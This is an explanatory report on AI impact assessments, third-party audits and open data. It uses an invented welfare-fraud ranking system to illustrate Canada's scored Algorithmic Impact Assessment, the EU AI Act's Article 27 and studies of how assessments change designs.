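# Ethics and environmental impact assessments and third-party audits of AI systems: design, effectiveness and limits

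## What are impact assessments, audits and open data meant to check?

Impact assessments, audits and open data are ways to check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system serves the public goals its makers and users claim for it, such as fair treatment, safety or low emissions. Laws require some of these checks, and companies carry out others by choice. Researchers and journalists also do their own, often without the company's help.

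There are four main instruments. An *ethics impact assessment* is a structured study of how an AI system may affect people's rights, welfare and fair treatment. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes it, and some laws call it an algorithmic or fundamental-rights impact assessment. An *environmental assessment* can be either a footprint assessment or a project environmental review. A footprint assessment measures the energy, water and materials an AI system uses and the emissions it causes. A project environmental review studies a planned site, such as a data centre, and the law may require it before the authorities approve the site. An *audit* systematically checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a finding. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither builds nor uses the system. *Open data* is the publication of data, documents or code about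 a system so that outsiders can do their own checks.

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an application form, into an output, such as a risk score. Training fits the model to its task by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model on new inputs. A system is one or more models together with the software, data and settings through which people use them.

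The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. These are often different organisations, and more than two may be involved. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that one company may make a component, a second may build on it and a third may buy the result, with no clear line between their responsibilities.

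### From goal to consequence

In an invented example, a city welfare office receives 50,000 benefit claims a year and has the staff to investigate 2,000 of them. It buys a system that a software vendor trained on the office's past investigations. The system scores every claim for the likelihood of error or fraud, and investigators take the 2,000 highest-scoring claims. An honest claimant with a high score may wait weeks for money while someone goes through their bank statements.

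The city council wants honest claimants to be treated equally whatever their nationality. Nobody can measure that goal directly, so the council sets a criterion for it. The share of honest claimants whom the system wrongly singles out may be at most 1.25 times as high for foreign nationals as for citizens.

The office then gathers evidence. It knows the truth only about claims it has investigated, so its staff also investigate a random sample of the claims that the system did not select. From both sets they estimate that 36,000 honest citizens and 12,000 honest foreign nationals applied, and that the system selected 720 of the citizens (2%) and 480 of the foreign nationals (4%). The other 800 claims at the top of the ranking contained errors or fraud. The judgement then requires only arithmetic, and the system fails because the rate for foreign nationals is twice the rate for citizens. The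 consequence is still open, since the council might suspend the system until the vendor repairs it, or might note the result and keep using it.

Impact assessments, audits and open data all depend on the same sequence: a societal goal, a criterion that represents it, evidence, a judgement, and a consequence if the judgement is bad. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the middle steps. Audit criteria are the requirements against which auditors compare their evidence. Objective evidence is data that support the existence or truth of something, which auditors may get by observation, measurement or test. A finding is the result of the comparison, and the audit's conclusion is the outcome the auditors reach after considering all the findings.

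The two ends of the chain are harder to standardise. Watkins and colleagues studied impact assessments in five fields, including privacy, human rights and public finance, and describe an "impact" as a stand-in for a harm that people suffer. The choice of stand-in depends partly on what is easy to measure, so a system can meet its criterion without achieving the goal behind it. In their example, analysts can measure a building project's effect on a city's tax base much more easily than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community.

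An assessment does not fix problems by itself. Watkins and colleagues use an account of public accountability in which someone must report to a forum and consequences must follow. A forum is a body, such as a court, regulator or council, that can judge the report and propose changes. If a welfare office writes a careful study but shows it to no one else, there is no forum. Diakopoulos (2026) likewise argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that others must understand and act on.

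### One system, four instruments

The welfare office would encounter the four instruments at different times. Before it signs the contract, its staff write an ethics impact assessment, which sets out what the system is for, whom it could hurt, what safeguards they plan, and whether a simpler method, such as picking claims at random, would do. Much of this can't be judged against a fixed standard. In *Outsider Oversight*, a study of audit regimes in and outside AI, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write that an audit compares a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations, whereas an impact assessment is more open-ended and covers the trade-offs behind the decision to release a system. They add that most proposals have the organisation assess itself, even where it must consult outsiders.

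The vendor and whoever runs the computers would do most of the footprint assessment. They would measure the electricity used for training and for scoring 50,000 claims a year, and add a share of the hardware and cooling water. The total would be slight for a small model that reads form fields, but larger if the vendor used a large language model to read every letter that claimants attach. No authority would order a project environmental review for one ranking system, but the data centre that hosts it and thousands of others might need one before construction.

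A third-party auditor would start with the council's 1.25 limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes two kinds of audit work, verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the vendor's statement that the model never receives a claimant's nationality. Evaluation measures how the system behaves, for example by comparing the 2% and 4% rates. Both depend on how much access the auditor gets.

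Open data would let people repeat parts of this work. The office cannot publish claimants' files, but it can publish its impact assessment, a description of the model and the yearly rates for each group. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on ways to make developers' claims checkable, treats such publications as something auditors can build on. It names model cards and datasheets, which are short public descriptions of a model and of a dataset. Commercial secrets and personal data should be shown only to the auditor, whose conclusions are then made public.

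| Instrument | Who does the work | When | Against what standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics impact assessment | Deployer or developer | Usually before use | Broad questions about rights, welfare and fairness | The organisation; regulators or the public where rules demand it |
| Footprint assessment | Developer, data-centre operator or researchers | During or after training and use | A method of measurement and accounting | Whoever receives the disclosure |
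| Project environmental review | Public authority or the project's builder | Before approval of a site | Effects and alternatives listed in law | Authorities and, as a rule, the public |
| Third-party audit | Auditor that neither builds nor uses the system | Before release or during use | Stated criteria | The client or regulator; often a summary for the public |
| Open data | The holder publishes, anyone may check | Any time after publication | Whatever the outside reader chooses | Everyone |

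Amsterdam ran a real project much like the invented one. Its tool, Smart Check, helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists three impact assessments and gives the status as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. The background was a national scandal in which an algorithm helped to bring false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes five years of effort to build a fair alternative. According to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, city officials found in their pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. After the journalists filed a public records request, the city also released several versions of the algorithm,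 with data on how it had scored real applicants. In this case, officials had criteria, gathered evidence on live applications and gave the system up.

An outsider who asks about the wrong step in a process may learn nothing about the model that matters. In October 2026 the British MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, a legal term for traits such as race and disability. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick out claims for review, with staff making every decision. The two statements can both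 be true, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not a fraud referral.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Under the ISO definitions, an organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, or has someone do it on its behalf. A party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, conducts a second-party audit. Independent auditing organisations or government agencies conduct third-party audits. The vendor's test of its own ranking model is a first-party check, the welfare office's test of the model before paying for it is a second-party check, and an inspection by a data protection regulator would be a third-party check.

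Sources disagree about whether an audit is third-party when the vendor hires a consulting firm to test its model. Raji and colleagues note that some would call this a third-party audit, while others would say it is not external oversight, because the vendor pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European Union law, classes it as a second-party audit and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired firm an external auditor. They use "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, including journalists and non-profits. Raji and colleagues, by contrast, say that investigations by journalists and academics have exposed serious faults in AI systems but do not conventionally count as audits.

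So the same newspaper investigation counts as a third-party audit in one paper but not as any kind of audit in another. The broad definition, which requires only that the auditor neither builds nor uses the system, usefully leaves payment as a separate question for each case. Given the inconsistent definitions, Raji and colleagues similarly conclude that readers should look at the actual arrangements behind an audit and give the label little weight.

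### Before deployment, after it, and again

A check before deployment is a forecast. The welfare office can run the model on last year's claims to see whom it would have singled out, while the office can still change the design or drop the purchase. However, it cannot yet see how investigators will treat a claimant with a high score. A check after deployment can examine real outcomes, but only after they have affected people. Watkins and colleagues report that supporters of later checks think the least predictable effects are likely to be the most important. They also note that the two kinds of check depend on each other, since anyone investigating a failure needs a record of the designers' earlier choices.

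A laboratory result may not hold under the conditions in which a system is used. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the product's default setting. Both were describing the same model, but they disagreed about which threshold police officers would use in practice.

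Even a sound audit result goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them while users change their behaviour. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and they propose combining deep periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest. They are writing about the most capable general-purpose models, which change unusually quickly. A benefit-ranking model may stay the same for a year, but the claims will change as rents rise, rules change and dishonest claimants learn what to leave out. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require audits at fixed intervals. Among the laws that Cen and Alur list, New York City's rule on automated hiring tools and the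 European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms, both call for yearly audits.

### Where the ideas come from

Impact assessment goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970. Members of Congress had concluded that federal agencies were themselves damaging the environment, and they wanted what the Environmental Law Reporter (1972) describes as an "action-forcing" mechanism, so that a pledge to protect nature would bind the agencies' daily work. The Act therefore required a "detailed statement" with every proposal for a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. In the wording of the U.S. Code (2015), the responsible official had to cover five matters:

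- the environmental impact of the action;
- the adverse effects that the agency could not avoid;
- the alternatives;
- the relation between short-term uses and long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The official also had to consult other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. Congress amended the provision in 2023, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

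The environmental impact statement had force beyond its contents because agencies had to respond formally to every comment they received, as *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recounts, and because people harmed by an agency's action could take it to court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) traces an executive order on environmental justice partly to such lawsuits, and argues that the relationships a law sets up between agencies and the people they affect matter more than what it tells agencies to write. The environmental statement was the model for early proposals on algorithms, as *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) notes, but a right to sue is harder to copy than a document. Watkins and colleagues observe that in human rights impact assessments, which companies such as Facebook have commissioned, the company hires the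 experts and then chooses what to change.

Auditing has older origins in company law. In the 1840s a British parliamentary committee investigated fraudulent companies. The resulting Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors every year, at least one of them chosen by the shareholders, and gave the auditors a right to inspect the books. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British inquiry into the audit market, judges these provisions ineffective because they did not ensure that auditors were independent or competent. Parliament made audits optional in 1856, then compulsory again for most companies in 1900 after more scandals, including one at a Glasgow bank that had hidden huge losses with false balance sheets. In the United States, during Senate hearings on the Securities Act of 1933, a representative of the accounting profession proposed mandatory audits.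 *Accounting Series Release No. 079* records that the senators debated at length whether the benefit to investors justified the cost to industry.

Social scientists developed a third tradition, which needs no cooperation from the organisation being tested. Vecchione and colleagues write that in the 1940s and 1950s, before US law protected civil rights, civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination to shame or persuade. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large studies in which real people looked for homes so that researchers could measure how race affected their treatment. Later researchers used written applications instead. In one well-known study, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, sent each employer four résumés with systematic differences, and compared the replies. Some audits of algorithms work the same way, using programs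 that pose as users of a website. The method would be awkward to use on the welfare office's ranking system, because a researcher who submitted invented benefit claims might be committing the fraud the system is meant to detect. Outsiders there have to rely on access the office grants or data it releases.

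## How is an ethics impact assessment of an AI system carried out?

An ethics impact assessment usually has eight steps. A team describes the system and its purpose, works out whom it affects, lists the possible harms, rates how severe and how likely each one is, and chooses safeguards. Someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. The organisation then publishes the result and specifies a date or event that will trigger a review. Laws and standards differ in which steps they require and how much they leave to the team's judgement.

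### The eight steps

The description has to cover more than the model. For the invented welfare office, it would include the data the model uses, how investigators act on its scores, and what happens to a claimant under investigation. If the staff describe only the software, later parts of the assessment will leave out the weeks an honest claimant waits for money, because the investigation causes that delay. The description should also name the simpler alternative, random selection, so that the office can compare the system with it.

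The team starts with claimants, but many of the people affected never use the system. A late payment also hurts claimants' children and landlords, for example. The team also looks for groups the system may treat differently, such as foreign nationals, or disabled people whose medical costs make their bank statements look unusual.

To find harms, a team can work through a list of rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out such a method for researchers applying for European Union (EU) funding. In one of its examples, the values that a companion robot suggests in a school may affect a child's education and freedom of thought and religion. In the welfare office, the same method would lead the team to consider not only late payments but also privacy, since investigators read bank statements, and the right to a remedy, since claimants may never learn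 why the office picked them.

The team then rates each harm. Under Mantelero's method, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the team gives each right its own rating of low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, and how hard it would be to remedy.

Likelihood is hard to rate because it depends on whose point of view the team takes. In the invented example, 1,200 of 48,000 honest claimants ended up under investigation. Each claimant's chance of this harm is 2.5%, but from the office's point of view it is practically certain to occur, more than 20 times a week. One team might rate the harm "unlikely" and another "almost certain" from the same facts, so the instructions must specify which point of view to use.

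Safeguards can change any part of the rating. If the office keeps paying claimants while it investigates them, a wrong selection does much less damage. If the vendor retrains the model, wrong selections may become rarer. A quick appeal makes them easier to undo. The team rates each harm again with the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk is called the residual risk. An appeals desk should lower the rating only if it has been funded and staffed.

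Someone with the power to stop the project then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. This decision should come before the contract is signed, because an office that has already signed has a strong reason to accept the risk. Publishing the assessment lets claimants, journalists and regulators compare the promised safeguards with what the office does. The office reviews the assessment on a fixed date to catch slow changes, such as a shift in who applies, and also when something changes suddenly, such as a new version of the model, a new use for the scores or a run of complaints.

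### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client, or helps an official make one. An administrative decision affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Systems still in testing are exempt.

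The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out as of 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas:

- **Project:** why the department wants to automate, whom it serves and whether it needs new legal authority.
- **System:** what the system can do, who developed it and who is accountable for it.
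- **Algorithm:** whether it can explain its outputs, whether it goes on learning in use and how it uses protected characteristics.
- **Decision:** what kind of decision the system makes or supports.
- **Impact:** effects on rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them.
- **Data:** whether the system uses personal information, how sensitive it is and what the department does about bias and accuracy.

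The mitigation questions cover consultations and a longer list of safeguards for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Every answer carries points, with more for questions the secretariat considers more important. The table shows the maximum for each area and, in the last column, made-up scores for the welfare office, as if it were a Canadian federal department.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Welfare office (invented) |
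|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

The raw impact score is the sum of the risk points. The tool deducts 15% from it only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The score after any deduction is the current score. The tool assigns the system one of four impact levels based on the current score as a percentage of the maximum, and the level determines what the department must do. The requirements in the next table come from the directive's 2023 text, which the secretariat has since amended.

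| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human role | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | System may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
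| IV: very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

Other duties grow with the level. At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation of common results, while at the two highest levels it must explain the decision to each client it refuses a benefit or service. Peer review begins at Level II, where the department consults at least one qualified expert and publishes the review or a summary. The expert may be an academic, a government specialist, a non-profit researcher or a hired contractor. Level IV requires at least two experts. Instead of consulting experts, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias before launch and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

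In the example, 80% of 77 is 61.6, so the office's 61 mitigation points earn no deduction. Its current score stays at 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts the system in Level III. If the office added one safeguard worth a single point, it would have 62 points and earn the deduction. Its current score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the system would drop to Level II. The office would then no longer need the deputy head's approval, its staff would no longer have to complete courses, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

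The deduction has this effect for every raw score from 87 to 99. For raw scores from 129 to 149, it moves a system from Level IV to Level III, so the department itself decides whether to let it operate, instead of the Treasury Board. A small difference in the risk answers can also change the level. Without the deduction, a raw score of 84 is just under 50% and gives Level II, while 87 is above 51% and gives Level III.

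Adding the areas' scores together also lets mild answers about data and software dilute grave answers about people. Suppose a system got the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and on the question about the decision, but no points elsewhere. It would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, and would be in Level II. No real system would score zero in every other area, but the example shows how large the dilution can be. The levels' descriptions refer to how lasting the effects are, but the total score determines the level.

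The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that never checked for a problem can therefore get a lower score than one that checked and found one. Counting an unknown as a high risk until someone finds the answer would instead give departments a reason to check.

Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, to confirm that the answers fit the system they built. They publish the second version and must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that have many clients, operate in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says a significant modification calls for a new assessment.

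The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include a lower-risk example, a machine-learning system for managing a claims workload, which got a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It earned no deduction and was in Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify clients. Such scores are not directly comparable across years. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the questions and scoring have changed over time, and an older version of the tool had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

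### What four other designs add

UNESCO published its *Ethical Impact Assessment* in 2023 to help governments apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. It is meant mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. Before the detailed questions, the team has to consider whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, and a poor answer is a reason to stop. Canada's questionnaire also includes questions about the reasons for automation, but the answers only add points to a total. The later questions in UNESCO's assessment follow the recommendation's principles, which include fairness, privacy, human oversight, sustainability and public awareness.

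HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 to support its treaty on AI, but governments are free to use other methods. The first of its four parts is a context-based risk analysis, which helps the team decide whether the system needs a full assessment, so that teams don't spend months assessing simple, low-risk systems. The other parts are a process for involving the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The team repeats the work as the system changes. HUDERIA devotes a full part to involving the people affected, whereas Canada's tool has four questions about it.

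Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds a legal duty that reaches some private companies. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the required contents:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

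The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products under the Act. The deployer must also update the information when it considers that something has changed. The list matches most of the first five steps above, but it has no scale for severity and no rule on when a risk is too great for deployment to go ahead.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that gives guidance on AI impact assessments but sets no requirements, so a company cannot fail it. It mainly adds advice on how to organise the assessment: who carries it out, when, who approves it, how the results feed into the company's other risk management, and which sensitive uses need closer study. It also has teams record benefits and foreseeable misuse alongside harms. A large company with hundreds of systems may need this organisational advice more than another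 list of rights, because its main difficulty is making sure that staff carry out the assessments and read them.

### Who has to do one in the EU and Colorado

Article 27 covers two groups of deployers. The first is public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Such services include education, healthcare, social services and housing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act. These deployers must assess any system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The second group is deployers of any kind that use AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but belongs to neither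 group, so Article 27 does not require it to do an assessment.

The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect a week earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service on that day come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore put a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to carry out an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

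EU privacy law already requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The omnibus also lets deployers refer to or copy parts of that assessment where it already meets the obligations of Article 27. This saves work, but Mantelero had warned against relying on the older document two months earlier. The method's text, as quoted by Rijo, says that when teams look at other rights through data protection categories, the reasons for their conclusions become hard to see. In the welfare office, a privacy assessment might confirm that investigators may lawfully read bank statements but leave out the unpaid rent.

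As of early December 2026, the official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment was still a draft. The European Commission published it for comment on 16 November, with a deadline of 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to test it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the template once the Commission finishes it. No one has yet carried out an assessment under a binding Article 27, so nothing is known about how well the duty works.

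Colorado has dropped the impact assessment requirement in the broad AI law it passed in 2024. Businesses had criticised the requirement, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM, and the law never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses and known limits, and deployers must tell people when such a system contributes to an important decision about them.

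The official summary of the new law mentions no impact assessment. If an insurer uses such a system to help turn someone down, it must explain the system's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires that review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". These rights help people who already know that a decision went against them, but they do not make the insurer consider whole groups of customers before it starts using the system.

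### Scores or judgement

Scoring makes assessments quick and comparable, and it ties the result to consequences. A Canadian department that rates its system as high-impact must carry out specific duties set for that level. But the score is less objective than it looks, because officials judged how many points each question is worth before they knew anything about the system being assessed.

Mantelero's method gives no overall number, so low ratings for other rights cannot dilute a "very high" rating for one right, as they can in Canada's total. However, two teams may rate the same harm differently, and no particular duty follows from a rating. The method also needs assessors with sound judgement. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, deployers and experts, and FRA (2025) reports that many of those who build, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess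 risks to rights systematically. Some help is now available. The Catalan data protection authority has released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), offers public bodies a five-phase procedure.

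The two approaches suit different tasks. A score is good for sorting hundreds of systems into those that need close study and those that don't. It is a poor guide to whether a single system should go ahead, because that depends on the worst harm it could do and who would suffer it, and a total score shows neither. A simple fix would be a rule that any grave and irreversible harm puts the system in a high level, whatever its total.

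### Insiders or outsiders

In Canada and under Article 27, the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment. Its staff know the process, can still change the plan, and may learn something from the work, but they also want the project to succeed. Teams can complete the Government of Canada's live questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they need. They can use the repeated attempts to see which safeguards are worth adding, or to work out which answers avoid a Level III rating.

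Outside review can catch the second kind of use if the reviewer is independent and sees the evidence behind the answers. Canada's peer review is only a partial check. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department contacts and selects its own reviewers, and Level I systems get no review. The department's own answers therefore determine whether anyone else reviews the system. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, an official review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review among the challenges and risks.

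Article 27 requires the deployer to notify a regulator, but the regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use. In EU research funding, by contrast, the funder's ethics panels review proposals before any money is paid, and under Mantelero's checklist they should request a rights assessment where a proposal lacks one. These reviewers do not work for the applicant, and their opinion can affect the applicant's funding. Having an outsider check a random sample of low-scoring systems would be an inexpensive way to improve self-assessment, since departments could not know in advance which answers would be checked.

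### Consultation before or after the design is fixed

People who live with a system's effects often know about harms that its designers miss. A claimant could tell the welfare office that a two-week delay means a missed rent payment and perhaps an eviction notice. If the office learns this before it writes the contract, it can require that payments continue during investigations or decide not to rank claims at all, whereas a week before launch it can probably only change a letter template.

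Canada's directive requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The questionnaire covers other consultations, including when they took place and what concerns they raised, but these consultations account for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department with full marks for its other safeguards would have 67 points, or 87%, and would earn the deduction without consulting anyone.

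Article 27 does not require consultation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, points out that Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals are not binding on their own. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. Consultation can also come too late to influence the model's design, because the duty falls on the deployer, which often buys a finished product after the developer has chosen the training data and the target of the prediction. It can still inform the deployer's decisions about setting thresholds, organising human oversight, opening a complaints channel or refusing to buy.

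Early consultation has its own weakness because people have little to react to. Few claimants can say much about a ranking model that does not exist yet, but more could respond to a list of the claims it would have picked last year. Canada's timetable of one assessment at the start of design and another before launch suggests consulting at both points, with different questions. Before buying anything, the welfare office could ask claimants' groups whether ranking claims is acceptable and on what conditions. It could then show them the trial results while it can still cancel.

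## Do ethics impact assessments change what is built or used?

Ethics impact assessments lead teams to notice possible harms, and there is some evidence that they change designs. There is almost no evidence that an assessment alone has stopped an organisation from using a system. The studies are few, and none of those below compares assessed systems with similar unassessed ones, so a team that changed its system after an assessment might have made the same change anyway.

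An assessment can identify a harm without changing the system or preventing its use. Staff at the invented welfare office might notice that honest claimants miss rent payments during an investigation, record this in the assessment and change nothing. They might instead change the design so that benefit payments continue during investigations, or the council might decide not to use the system at all.

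### Harms noticed

The largest of the studies comes from an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. In 2021 the company set common requirements for its algorithmic systems, and product teams completed assessments with help from trained representatives. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 of these assessments, along with interviews with eight employees. The template had more than two dozen questions, including what the worst realistic errors were and whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or musicians.

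The teams described harms specific to their products. One model compiled an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, so it left out musicians with short catalogues. Rankings based on popularity could keep newer musicians from earning a living, and fraud checks could cancel the subscriptions of genuine customers. Listeners in countries where the company had little data might get worse recommendations. Ashar and colleagues sorted the harms by theme but did not count them, so it is unclear how many of the 107 teams found a serious problem, or how many of the harms had already happened.

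A smaller trial shows how much an impact assessment depends on the guidance a team gets. Open Loop, a programme that Facebook started and supported, asked ten AI companies to test a mock law on impact assessments between September and November 2020. Each company simulated an assessment of one of its own applications, at first with only the text of the law. Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, report that most companies considered only faults in how their systems worked, such as biased data and poor performance. They mostly left out wider effects, such as people losing control over decisions or relying too much on the software.

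The organisers then gave the companies a playbook with a step-by-step method, a list of values, and examples of harms and safeguards. After reading it, all ten said they would change their assessments. But participants often did not rate how severe a risk was or how much of it would remain after the safeguards. Without those ratings, a manager gets a list of problems but little help deciding whether to go ahead.

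Facebook also designed and ran the trial with a consulting firm while the European Union was preparing its AI rules. Andrade and Kontschieder recommended that lawmakers prescribe a procedure for finding high-risk uses and avoid fixed lists of sectors or uses. Facebook had an interest in that advice because it develops automated systems. The finding about incomplete ratings is easier to trust because it counts against the procedure they recommended.

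Even a published and peer-reviewed assessment can leave out something that matters to the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make the final decision on every application, and the system cannot refuse anyone. The department assessed the system as Level II (moderate impact) and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

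*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada, with about 5% in groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. Many applicants wrote about waiting. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant, needed her parents' support and feared a second refusal would hurt later applications. The researchers argue that the assessment does not adequately cover the harm of waiting and uncertainty. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation, which leaves little room to describe such effects.

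The Reddit posts do not show that the sorting system caused the delays. People who post there are not a representative sample, and the system may even shorten the wait for applicants it finds eligible. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in the questionnaire than of harm caused by the algorithm.

### Designs changed

Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments at the streaming company helped start projects that improved recommendations and search. They say the assessments also helped teams use less personal data and add safeguards against accidentally promoting content. These are the company's own accounts, and the researchers give no measurements of the improvements. They also say that assessments do not always produce solutions or momentum within the organisation.

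The obstacles fell into three groups:

- **Methods:** teams lacked agreed measures of fairness and did not know how large a difference between groups should trigger action. Some systems had to respond within a tenth of a second, which limited the tests that teams could run.
- **Infrastructure:** some teams had inherited old code that nobody fully understood. Others depended on data from systems that belonged to other teams, whose priorities they could not set.
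- **Resources:** teams often lacked the time and engineers for the tests. Work that they had identified themselves lost out to other product work until the company made it a priority.

Most of these obstacles arise after a team has noticed a harm, so a longer questionnaire would do little about them. Setting aside engineers and money to fix harms would probably help more. Ashar and colleagues also suggest that companies include this work in staff goals and performance reviews, because employees lost interest when they could not see what an assessment would lead to.

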